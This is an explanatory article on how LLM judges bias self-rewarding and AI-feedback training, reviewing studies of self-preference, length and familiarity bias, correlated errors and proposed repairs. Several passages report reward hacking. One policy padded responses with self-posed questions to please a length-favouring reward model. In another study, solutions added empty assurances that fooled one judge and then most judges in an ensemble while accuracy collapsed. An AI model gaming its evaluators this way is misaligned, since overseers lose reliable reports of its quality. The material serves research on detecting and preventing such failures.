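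Wataoka and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with people's votes on 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own response to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other response. The difference, 0.52, is their measure of self-preference. This measure has the same weakness as the measure of length bias. People preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of the decided comparisons, so an uncertain judge that guessed in favour of GPT-4 would usually be right.

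For the open models whose probabilities the researchers could read, they grouped pairs of responses by the difference in perplexity. Most of the judges favoured the response with lower perplexity, meaning the more familiar one, and several did so more strongly than people did. For most judges, the pattern was similar whether or not one of the responses was their own, which suggests that they favour familiar text regardless of its source. The researchers couldn't run this test on GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference, because its probabilities weren't available.

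Two samples from one model can differ in perplexity, so a judge that prefers familiar text could favour one over the other. In a self-rewarding loop, such a judge would favour responses with more predictable wording, and training would make the model's wording more predictable still. This form of sharpening could contribute to the loss of variety over repeated rounds. But this is all inference, because Wataoka and colleagues compared responses from different models.

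The effect may also be modest. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity between two answers in different languages. If a correlation of −0.35 held among one model's own samples, the response with lower perplexity would win about 61% of the time. Some of those responses would deserve to win, since garbled or mistaken text also tends to have high perplexity.

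### How much self-preference is bias?

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng linked a model's preference for its own news summaries to its ability to recognise them. Later studies examined whether models prefer their own output because it is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions, where a program can check which answer is right. In pairs with only one correct answer, when the largest Qwen 2.5 model preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct 97% of the time.

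But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, the same judge still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Suppose that in 100 pairs with only one right answer, the judge's own answer is right in 95, and it chooses its own every time in those. If it also chooses its own answer in four of the other five, it chooses itself 99 times and is correct in 95 of them, or 96%.

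A judge that picks its own wrong answer could be showing self-preference or poor judgement on a hard question. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two with a control. They took questions that the judge had answered worse than a rival and replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge votes for the substitute just as often, self-preference can't explain the vote.

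Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. On news summaries, which Panickssery and colleagues studied, the effect reversed. GPT-4 was about 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's. A sizeable effect remained for some stronger judges. The largest Qwen 2.5 model chose its own wrong answer to multiple-choice questions 62% of the time, 19 percentage points more often than it chose a substitute, though only 50 questions qualified.

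Roytburg and colleagues attribute the 89.6% to the judge's uncertainty on hard questions, but their control would also remove any taste that applies to other models' text. If a judge favours long or familiar answers, it will favour a substitute that is equally long or familiar, and the subtraction will cancel the preference. The result is therefore strong evidence that authorship matters less than earlier studies suggested, but weaker evidence that judges have no harmful tastes. The control may remove the tastes that can lead a judge to prefer one of two responses from the same model.

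In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found self-preference even when the judge only had to say whether a response met a specific criterion. They counted how often each of 12 judges wrongly said that a response met a criterion, and divided the rate for the judge's own responses by the rate for unrelated models' responses. On a programming benchmark, most judges had a ratio clearly above 1, usually below 2.5. GPT-5's ratio was 20, but its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so the ratio compares rates of a fairly rare mistake. On a test of simple formatting instructions, only two judges had a ratio clearly above 1.

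Strong models' mistakes may be subtler and harder to catch, so Pombal and colleagues also compared responses that were similarly hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups, and to zero in the easiest. Like Roytburg and colleagues, they found that part of the effect remains after controlling for difficulty, at least in some strong models.

Their results are evidence against familiarity as the explanation. Among the quarter of responses with the lowest perplexity, the average ratio on the programming benchmark was 1.48, though a judge's own responses might still have been the most familiar within that group. The ratio varied more clearly with recognition. It was 1.88 for responses that the judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't.

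This matters for self-rewarding training because a model recognises only some of its own responses. If recognition raises a response's score, a recognised response has an advantage over an unrecognised one in the same pair, and training would then favour responses that are typical of the model. Recognised responses may differ from the rest in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't establish that recognition causes the bias.

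*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, instead keeps the responses fixed and changes the judge, subtracting the preferences of people and of six unrelated judges. Most judges still favoured responses from their own model or model family. This control removes tastes that all judges share but leaves any preference for text that is familiar to one judge in particular.

### From biased verdicts to a changed policy

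None of these self-preference studies trained a policy on the judge's verdicts. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, making training stall and degrade sooner, but they leave testing this to future work. There is much more direct evidence that training amplifies a judge's preference for length, and some of it comes from pipelines with a separate judge. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a company used reinforcement learning to train a language model against a reward model that favoured long responses. The policy began to ask itself extra questions and answer them, which raised its reward. Training became useful again after the developers multiplied the reward by a length penalty and held the policy closer to its starting point. Responses on one test then averaged 1,220 tokens, compared with 2,010 under another training recipe.

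Milder corrections may have little effect. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested two in iterative DPO. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward shortened the average response by only 1%, from 1,709 to 1,689, and adding a length term to the DPO loss shortened it by 6%.

A self-rewarding judge also changes as the policy trains, which could make a taste grow faster than it would under a fixed reward model. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted some of the judge's labels in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, and a judge that kept updating did far more damage after the first round than a frozen copy. They tested wrong labels, not tastes, but the same comparison would work for a taste for familiar text. An experimenter could run the loop once with a frozen judge and once with an updating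 one, have an outside judge grade every response, and track whether chosen responses have lower perplexity than rejected ones of equal quality. Training another copy only on pairs matched for perplexity would show how much of the change in the policy came from that taste.

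## What happens when the model picks the wrong winner?

A judge with no bias toward length or familiar wording can still choose the worse response because it is mistaken about the subject. When the same model writes and judges the responses, it often misses its own mistakes.

Suppose a prompt asks for the final price of a $100 coat after its price rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. The answer is $96, but a model that treats the two changes as cancelling out will usually answer $100. If one of its four responses reaches $96, the same mistake can lead the model to mark that response down when it acts as judge.

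### Why the errors go together

A judge's overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose a model always answers 70 of 100 questions correctly but has learned a misconception about the other 30, which it answers correctly only occasionally. As judge, it may assess every answer to the 70 correctly, but those answers are all right, so they never produce a pair that compares a right answer with a wrong one. All such pairs come from the other 30 questions, where the judge has the same misconception. It could therefore be right on 70% of questions and still be wrong on nearly every pair that could help the model correct a mistake.

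A model's errors in judging rarely match its errors in answering completely. A response that works through the price step by step may help the judge see that $120 less 20% is $96. A positive generation-verification gap means that the model's selections improve its answers on average, but selection can still make them worse on some questions.

On those questions, each wrong label makes the next one more likely. DPO raises the probability of $100 and lowers that of $96. If $96 starts at 25%, four samples include it at least once 68% of the time. When its probability drops to 10%, that chance falls to 34%, and at 2% it is only 8%, so the model soon usually has no right answer to choose. The update also changes the judge, which may be why an updating judge did more damage than a frozen one in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

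### Three measures of a wrong reward

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) made the closest study of this loop in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, which appeared at ICML 2026. They worked mainly on mathematics, where they could compare the model's rewards with the correct answers. They trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those scoring above the group's average more likely.

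Most of their tests replaced written judgements with a vote. Under majority voting, a response scores 1 if its final answer is the most common in the group and 0 otherwise. Under frequency scoring, it receives the share of the group that gave the same answer. The researchers then measured three things:

- **Noise** is the average difference between the reward a response received and the reward it deserved.
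- **Coupling** is one minus the average difference between the reward used in training and the one that the policy's own answers would produce. It equals 1 when the policy alone determines its reward.
- **Skew** is the ratio of under-rewarding (of right answers) to over-rewarding (of wrong ones), minus the ratio expected if errors were equally common for both. A negative value means too much over-rewarding.

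Suppose ten of 16 responses to the coat question say $100, four say the correct $96 and two say $104. Majority voting gives the wrong reward to 14 of the responses, so the noise is 0.875. Frequency scoring gives 0.625 to $100 and 0.25 to $96, which lowers the noise to 0.59 but still ranks the wrong answer highest. If all 16 responses say $100, the noise reaches 1. Every response then has the same score, so GRPO has no difference to learn from and doesn't correct the mistake.

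The skew shows up only across many prompts. On the coat question alone, the ratio of under-rewarding to over-rewarding is 4 to 10, or 0.40, slightly above the expected 0.33. Adding a second prompt that all 16 responses answer correctly raises the expected ratio to 1.67 but leaves the actual ratio at 0.40, so the skew becomes −1.27.

Tan and colleagues separated the effects by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on generated arithmetic problems and altering the true rewards in controlled ways. More noise lowered final accuracy and eventually made training collapse. At the same noise level, over-rewarding wrong answers did more harm than under-rewarding right ones. Stronger coupling helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

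They also took ordinary majority voting and corrected some of its errors during training:

| Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

Part of this difference arises because a wrong answer can win the vote only if more responses give it than give the right one. The 96.0% is more surprising, because it means the model did about as well by skipping the prompts it misjudged as it did when trained with all the correct answers (93.2%). Without over-rewards, every response to a prompt with a wrong majority scores zero, so GRPO gets no training signal from that prompt and in effect skips it. A self-rewarding model can't skip these prompts directly, because it can't identify them.

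### Voting across copies of the model

The repair that Tan and colleagues propose, reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), makes the vote less dependent on one policy. By default it trains two copies of the starting model on different shares of the prompts. Each copy writes eight responses to a prompt, and a program pools all 16 and finds the leading answer. A response's reward is

$$r = (1-\alpha)\,s + \alpha\,h$$

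where s is the share of the pool with the same answer, h is 1 for the leading answer and 0 for any other, and α is the ensemble's confidence in the leading answer. The program also trains on fewer of the leading responses when confidence is low. At the end, the researchers merge the copies' parameters into one model.

If α is 0.6 in the coat example, the answer $100 gets 0.85 and $96 gets 0.10. The formula reduces the effect of the mistake but doesn't reverse it, so much of the benefit must come from cases where pooling changes which answer leads. The arithmetic results fit this, since pooling the votes of several copies raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.6%, and the other parts of the method raised it to 71.5%.

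The table gives average accuracy per attempt. The competition problems come from six benchmarks, and the model trained for them has 7 billion parameters.

| Source of the reward | Competition mathematics | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7% | 41.5% |
| The model as prompted judge | 13.4% | 48.3% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 57.4% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 71.5% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% | 93.2% |

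The paper's headline figures are a 6.2% improvement over the best earlier method and a 3.6% shortfall from true labels. Both are relative and apply to competition mathematics, where the best earlier method scored 35.3%. On arithmetic, RLER scored almost 22 points below training with correct answers, even with four copies. The prompted judge, the closest of these methods to Yuan and colleagues' own, roughly halved accuracy on the competition problems but slightly improved it on arithmetic.

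RLER's copies start from the same model, so they share its misconceptions. In the competition run, the pooled vote beat the average copy by 0.5 points at the start, 4.9 points two-fifths of the way through and 2.1 points at the end, so the copies' errors overlapped more again late in training. The method also rarely skips the prompts it gets wrong. It trained on 11.3 of the 16 responses on average when the leading answer was wrong, compared with 12.0 when it was right. Choosing among the responses did reduce the noise on wrong prompts, from 65.5% to 50.5%.

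### Asking the previous round's model

Training several copies takes extra memory. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the model from the previous round, which already exists, as a second judge. The paper addresses overconfident labelling, in which a hard label trains the model to prefer one of two responses of nearly equal quality.

The experiments used Llama models of about 7 billion parameters, which judged responses poorly when prompted to do so. Each response was therefore scored by the reward implied by DPO, which measures how much more likely the current model is to produce that response than the initial model. This reward is higher for responses that resemble the winners of earlier rounds, including winners that were wrongly chosen.

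In each round, the current model writes five responses to a prompt, and both it and the previous model rank them. The consistency rate C is the share of the ten possible pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The DPO loss then uses C as a soft label, much as Bai and colleagues used their judge's probabilities. The chosen label gets weight C and its reverse gets weight 1 − C. When C is 0.5, the two weights are equal, so the loss favours neither response.

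The argument for CREAM is that the model should learn less from pairs on which the rankings conflict. But the algorithm uses one value of C for the whole round, so a pair that both models ranked the same way gets as much softening as one they disputed. Wang and colleagues also tested a fixed value of C chosen by search, which helps to show how much the agreement itself contributes. These are average accuracies on five tests of science, common sense and arithmetic:

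| | Llama 3 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 80.2% | 49.4% |
| Two rounds of self-rewarding | 80.7% | 40.1% |
| Two rounds with fixed softening | 81.3% | 50.0% |
| Two rounds of CREAM | 83.4% | 50.5% |
| Two rounds with an outside reward model and task labels | 82.1% | 59.4% |

Ordinary self-rewarding badly damaged Llama 2, and softening the labels by a fixed amount prevented nearly all of the damage. Basing the amount on measured agreement, as CREAM does, added only half a point. For Llama 3 it added two points, and CREAM beat training on outside labels, partly because the model trained on those labels lost almost five points on GSM8K in its second round. Llama 2 with CREAM remained nine points behind the version trained on outside labels.

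### Two judges inside one model

A model trained with DPO can be used to rank responses in two ways, by prompting it for a verdict or by computing the reward that DPO implies. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods during self-rewarding training of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The methods disagreed on the winner for 49.5% of newly written pairs in the first round, 50.3% in the second and 52.5% in the third.

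A judge that guesses would disagree with any other judge equally often, on half of all pairs. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the prompted judge picked the right response only about half the time. The disagreement may therefore reflect one very weak judge more than a conflict between two competent ones.

Their method, self-consistent internal rewards (SCIR), adds a loss that applies when either ranking is more than 70% confident about a pair. The loss trains the other ranking towards the same preference and makes it more confident. DPO then uses only the pairs on which the two rankings agree. To reduce errors from prompt wording and response position, the researchers average the prompted judge's results over two prompts and both orders of the responses.

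After three rounds, SCIR raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 10.8% to 24.9%. Ordinary self-rewarding left it at 10.7%, and training with an outside reward model raised it to 15.9%. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the third round, the model reached 22.7% without the consistency loss and 22.4% without the agreement filter. It had scored 18.5% before that round, so neither part accounts for most of that round's gain. Accuracy on GSM8K barely changed (36.6% before and 36.5% after), which the researchers attributed to a small learning rate and training prompts unlike that test.

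On RewardBench, verdicts on which the two rankings agreed were more accurate than those of either ranking alone, which is direct evidence that the filter selects better labels. But for the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the accuracy of these agreed verdicts fell from round to round when training didn't include SCIR's consistency loss, and rose when it did.

### Does agreement mean the answer is right?

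These repairs all treat agreement as a sign of correctness. How good a sign it is depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. If two judges are each right about a share a of pairs and agree on a share q, their accuracy on the agreed pairs is

$$\frac{a - (1-q)/2}{q}$$

Two independent judges that are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of pairs, and the agreed verdicts are 84% accurate. If two judges with the same accuracy agree on 92% of pairs, they share more mistakes, and the agreed verdicts are only 72% accurate, barely better than one judge alone.

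Wang and colleagues observed the higher agreement rate. Under CREAM, agreement between successive models rose from 73% to 92% in one round, while the accuracy of the rankings stayed at or below 70%. They measured agreement and accuracy on different sets of pairs, so the 72% is not a result, but it illustrates how a consistency rate can approach 1 while more than a quarter of the labels are wrong. Their convergence theorem has the same limitation, because it proves only that the loss converges and doesn't address whether the labels are correct.

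Repeating a judgement has a similar weakness. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, had a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model check 60 solutions to logic puzzles. With the best of four prompts, a single verdict and a majority vote of three were each right 60% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right 65% of the time. Accuracy did rise when the researchers kept only solutions on which a large majority of repeated checks agreed.

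In the coat example, 15 of 16 responses give the wrong answer, $100, and one gives $96. The previous round's model also ranks $100 first. The prompted judge prefers it in both orders, and so does the reward implied by DPO, because earlier rounds raised that answer's probability. Majority voting gives $100 the full reward, this prompt raises CREAM's consistency rate, SCIR keeps the pair, and RLER also rewards $100 if its copies share the error. Every internal measure marks this incorrect label as unusually reliable.

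Tan and colleagues' arithmetic results suggest that such cases are common after training. Before training, their small Qwen model solved 89.2% of the test problems at least once in 16 attempts. Training with majority voting raised its average accuracy from 41.5% to 57.4% but cut that share to 60.2%, so all 16 attempts were wrong on about 40% of problems, up from 11%. The published figures don't show whether the 16 wrong answers matched one another, but the training rewarded matching answers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call this kind of failure a "self-consistent illusion" in *Co-rewarding*.

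*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explicitly rewards the judge for consistency. The model writes four responses, compares each pair several times and ranks the responses by how often they win. A judgement earns +1 if it fits the overall ranking and −1 if it contradicts it, so a judge that always prefers $100 earns the full reward. Training raised the length-controlled win rate of Qwen3-8B from 52.4% to 59.9%, but only to 54.5% without the judge's reward. Rewarding consistency therefore seems to help on open-ended requests, but the experiments evaluate the responses and not the judge's accuracy against human or true labels.

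In one ablation that didn't swap the order of the responses, the judge developed a preference for the second one. If a judge always picks the second response in a fixed order, its ranking has no contradictions, so the consistency reward can't discourage this bias.

### How far short of true labels?

Qi and colleagues also measured how much performance a model loses by labelling its own pairs. They used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which from their statements. Each puzzle has one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder. They trained the models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight.

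For each puzzle, the model wrote eight solutions and checked each one 16 times. By default, a solution counted as correct if at least 60% of the checks approved it and as incorrect if at least 60% rejected it. The researchers discarded the rest and trained the model with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. In a second variant, the model revised its solutions using its own feedback, and each pair was a rejected solution and the approved revision that followed it. For comparison, the researchers also labelled solutions using the true answers.

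| Model | Before training | Own labels | Own labels with revision | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

The largest Gemma model came within a point of the result with true labels, but size doesn't fully explain the results, because the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained only two of a possible 13 points. The figures for own labels without revision also overstate how well the smallest model did, because they use the best of four approval thresholds for each Gemma model. At the default threshold of 60%, the 1B model's accuracy fell to 5.6%.

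Further training helped the 4B model less each time. Three rounds on its own labels brought it to 44.1%. A curriculum that moved on to puzzles with four or five people reached 44.8%, the best result without true labels. Mixing the two kinds of label within that curriculum shows where the true ones matter:

| Labels for 2–3 people | Labels for 4–5 people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 44.8% |
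| True | Own | 48.0% |
| Own | True | 53.3% |
| True | True | 53.3% |

Training on the model's own labels worked as well as training on true labels in the easy stage, but scored more than five points lower in the hard stage. This fits the account of correlated errors, since the puzzles a model is least able to solve are also the ones it is least able to check.

The labels were poor at first. Given 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, the 4B model approved 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones, so only 55% of its approvals were correct. After one round of training, it approved 31 right solutions and 9 wrong ones, so 78% of its approvals were correct. The loop improved the judge, at least on these puzzles. They came from the training set, however, and may have become familiar to the model.

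Self-labelling also did not destroy the model's ability to find right answers, whereas majority voting did in Tan and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. The 4B model solved 78.0% of puzzles at least once in 32 attempts before training and 78.8% after three rounds, while its accuracy on a single attempt rose by 13 points. It became more reliable on puzzles it could already solve sometimes, but learned to solve almost none of the others.

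The gains were smaller with a broader set of training prompts. After training on 20,000 prompts from OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning problems that includes proofs and open scientific questions, the 4B model's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on a set of 500 competition problems and stayed level on GSM8K. Many of the training prompts have no answer that a program can check, so the researchers couldn't measure how much true labels would have added. Doubling the number of self-labelled pairs to 40,000 improved results little further and slightly lowered accuracy on two of the five tests.

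## How much outside information does the loop need?

In Qi and colleagues' logic-puzzle experiment, once the model had true labels for the hard puzzles, true labels for the easy ones added nothing. A self-rewarding model may therefore need outside help on only some of its prompts, although it usually can't tell which ones. Four kinds of outside signal can provide that help:

| Outside signal | What it can correct | Main cost | Main weakness |
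|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | Confident errors | Finding prompts with known answers | Doesn't cover tone, safety or most open-ended requests |
| Another model as judge | Errors and tastes peculiar to the policy | Running a second model | Misses errors that both models make |
| Written principles or rubrics | Vague standards | Little, once someone has written them | The judge still has to interpret them |
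| A small set of human labels | Consistent bias in the judge | Annotators' time | Gives a rough estimate of the bias |

### Checkable answers

In *HRLAIF* (2024), Li, Xiao and colleagues at Tencent matched the labelling method to the type of prompt. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, with GPT-3.5 as judge. When people checked the judge's labels, 78% were right for open questions, but only 56% for mathematics and 48% for multiple-choice questions, about as good as guessing. The judge tended to favour detailed, attractively written answers even when they were wrong.

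For those two types of prompt, their hybrid method uses the known answer:

1. The judge extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with the known one.
2. Every correct response beats every incorrect one.
3. The judge compares the reasoning of the correct responses. Two incorrect responses count as a tie and contribute nothing to the reward model's training.

Labelling accuracy rose to 80% for mathematics and 82% for multiple choice. The cost of labelling nine responses to a prompt rose only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35. Human labels for the 36 pairs those responses form would cost ¥227 at the price per pair the researchers quote, although they give the total as about ¥150.

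People then assessed the trained models on 240 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer:

| Model | Satisfactory answers | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.9% | 50.0% |
| Plain AI labels | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Hybrid labels | 65.0% | 56.9% |

Training on plain AI labels produced answers that people preferred, but fewer of them were satisfactory. The researchers found that training had improved the style, mostly in answers that were already good, while the extra detail had introduced errors in other answers.

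The hybrid model's gain over the starting model is only five answers out of 240, so it could be chance. The benchmarks give stronger evidence that the known answers prevented damage. After 360 training steps, the average score on four tests had fallen from 47.3 to 39.4 with plain labels but was still 47.3 with hybrid labels. With much longer training, both models got worse. In mathematics, all three models gave satisfactory answers to 25% of the prompts, which shows little sign of new ability.

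### Another model's probabilities

Most requests have no known answer, but a second model may notice mistakes that the policy would miss. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, use the second model without asking it for a verdict. In the simplest version of their method, the reward is the average log-probability that the other model gives to the response's T tokens:

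$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_{\text{other}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This reward pulls the policy towards the other model's way of writing. It also favours predictable text, a preference that Wataoka and colleagues found in many judges. Without a constraint, the policy could maximise the reward by always writing the text that is most predictable to the other model.

The researchers trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, varying only which model supplied the probabilities. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, and a tie counts as half a win in the win rates.

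| Source of the probabilities | Win rate against the untrained model | Win rate against Qwen's own instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| A model with random weights | 55.8% | 22.8% |
| The same Qwen model | 63.0% | 25.2% |
| A larger Gemma model | 70.0% | 34.0% |

The larger Gemma model was clearly the most useful. Part of that advantage may come from copying a more capable model, as in Sharma and colleagues' experiments, and not only from independent information about the policy's errors. A model with random weights contains no information about good answers, so some of the improvement does not come from judgement.

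In another experiment, Gorbett and Shirazi report that their method matched DPO on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, although it lost slightly more often than it won, with a head-to-head win rate of 44%. They did not test long training runs, in which the policy might start to imitate the other model's style or lose variety.

### A trick that fools several judges

Rentschler and Roberts (2026) did train for longer in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on GSM8K, using the same model as judge. The judge read the problem, the solution and then the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability of "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training with the true answers. A frozen copy of the judge worked about as well as one that changed with the policy.

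As training continued, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions began to repeat the final answer or include empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". These phrases made the judge more likely to answer "Yes" to a wrong solution.

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four judges: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because the policy found phrases that earned high rewards from most of the judges. Averaging helps when only one judge has a weakness, but most of these judges shared the same one.

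Giving the judge a few known answers worked much better. When its prompt included the correct answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable. With only 1%, accuracy declined slightly. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the problems with known answers keep the judge's standard of correctness from drifting.

The logarithm in the reward may also help explain why so few answers were enough. Suppose an empty assurance raises the judge's probability of "Yes" from 90% to 95%, which raises the reward by only 0.05. If the judge can see that the answer is wrong, the probability might be 0.01%, which makes the reward 9.1 lower than for a correct answer at 90%. If this happens on 1% of problems, the average loss is 0.09, which is more than the assurance gains on the other 99%. Rare failures would not lower the average so much if the reward were limited to 0 or 1, so 1% might not be enough for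 other methods.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Like the agreement checks within a single model, a second judge helps only as far as its errors differ from the first judge's.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with three wrong options, models guessing at random would match a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, between models from the same developer and between models with the same base architecture. Replacing a weak judge with a stronger one may therefore reduce the number of errors but leave errors that a strong policy is more likely to share, which makes them harder to correct through training. Some of this agreement may arise because accurate models, when wrong, tend to choose the answers that are closer to being right.

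Different kinds of judge also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language models with Jev, a newer type of judge called a decision model. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, and a decision model from a second vendor showed much the same pattern. More expensive versions did not remove the correlation. The study did not establish whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading, a reluctance to award top marks or unstated conventions that the human raters followed. The human raters also disagreed with one another on close pairs.

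### Judges that favour their students

A different judge may not help if it wrote some of the policy's training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge favours models trained on its own output. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote responses to 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate student model on each set. The three original models then judged the students' answers against each other.

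The preference leakage score measures how far each judge rates its own student's win rate above the average of the two judges. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than that. The score is the average of this result and the equivalent result for Gemini's student.

For Mistral 7B students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o and Llama could still be biased, because if both judges favor the same style, both raise the same student's win rate and the difference cancels.

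The size of the effect depended on how the preference reached the student. These are the average scores for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students:

| Relationship or training method | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on the judge's own responses | 23.6% |
| Supervised training on responses from a model that the judge had taught | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Supervised training, with a judge from the same series as the data's author | 8.9% |
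| Supervised training, with a judge from an older series in the same family | 2.8% |
| DPO on the judge's preferences between the student's own responses | 5.2% |

The last row is the closest to RLAIF. A judge's verdicts transferred much less of its style than its written responses did, which is reassuring for training with a separate judge. But if a developer uses the same model to write the seed data and later to judge the policy, the judge may reward its own style, which the policy learned from the seed data.

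The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, so they probably did not favour them deliberately. The students did have distinctive styles, since a small classifier was right 82% of the time about which of three students had written a response. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the GPT-4o and Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

The researchers also tested fixes on examples that people had labelled, measuring how much more often GPT-4 was wrong in its student's favour than against it. Changing the prompt left this difference roughly the same (17.8 points before and 18.3 after), but adjusting GPT-4's scores using a held-out set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

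### Rubrics and what they leave open

Written principles specify what the judge should look for, which can stop it from rewarding an attractive style by default. A rubric is more detailed and lists separate criteria for a prompt. In *EVOLM*, Li and colleagues had a model write its own rubrics for a small frozen judge, and found that training made the criteria more concrete. The share of criteria that were only a label, with no description, fell from 21.9% to 0.3%, while the share that stated a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%.

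For one mathematics problem, the rubric gave 80% of the weight to whether the response reached an area of 144. A small judge can check for that number far more reliably than it can follow a proof, so the rubric makes the judge more consistent. But the number came from the model, and if it is wrong, the rubric rewards every response that repeats the mistake.

Taking rubrics from a stronger model did not help either. Policies trained with rubrics from GPT-4.1 averaged 66.7% on 12 benchmarks, slightly less than those trained with rubrics from the untrained Qwen model. Policies trained with an outside reward model had the lowest average, 59.7%, although that model was by far the best at picking the better response on RewardBench 2 (86.4%, against 46.0% for the trained rubrics). The researchers attribute this to the policy exploiting the reward model. An outside judge can be accurate on a fixed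 test and still be a poor guide for training.

On medical questions, the model's trained rubrics ranked pairs of responses in the same order as experts' rubrics 58.4% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4.1's rubrics and 50% for guessing. The model's rubrics were therefore better than GPT-4.1's but still a weak substitute for the experts'.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few trusted ones

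A small set of human labels can do more than add a few good pairs to the training data. If the judge also labels those pairs, the disagreements give an estimate of its bias, which training can then subtract. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^{\text{AI}}_{\text{many}} - \big(\mathcal{L}^{\text{AI}}_{\text{few}} - \mathcal{L}^{\text{human}}_{\text{few}}\big)$$

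The first term is the loss on a large set of AI-labelled pairs. The other two use the small set, once with the judge's labels and once with the human labels. The method also reweights the small set if its responses come from a different source.

Suppose a judge chooses the longer response in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 pairs with human labels, it also chooses the longer response 70% of the time, but people do so only 50% of the time. Subtracting this 20-point difference from the judge's 70% on the full set gives an estimate of 50%. This corrects the judge's average preference but doesn't show which of its 10,000 labels are wrong.

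Xia and colleagues tested the method with three judges they had deliberately biased. One favoured the first response, one the longer response, and one the response more probable under its own model. Trusted labels covered 20% of the data. The table shows win rates against the starting model's text for film reviews, and against responses from the dataset for the other tasks.

| Task and bias | Mixed labels, uncorrected | Mixed labels, corrected | Trusted labels throughout |
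|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, first position | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, length | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue, familiar text | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

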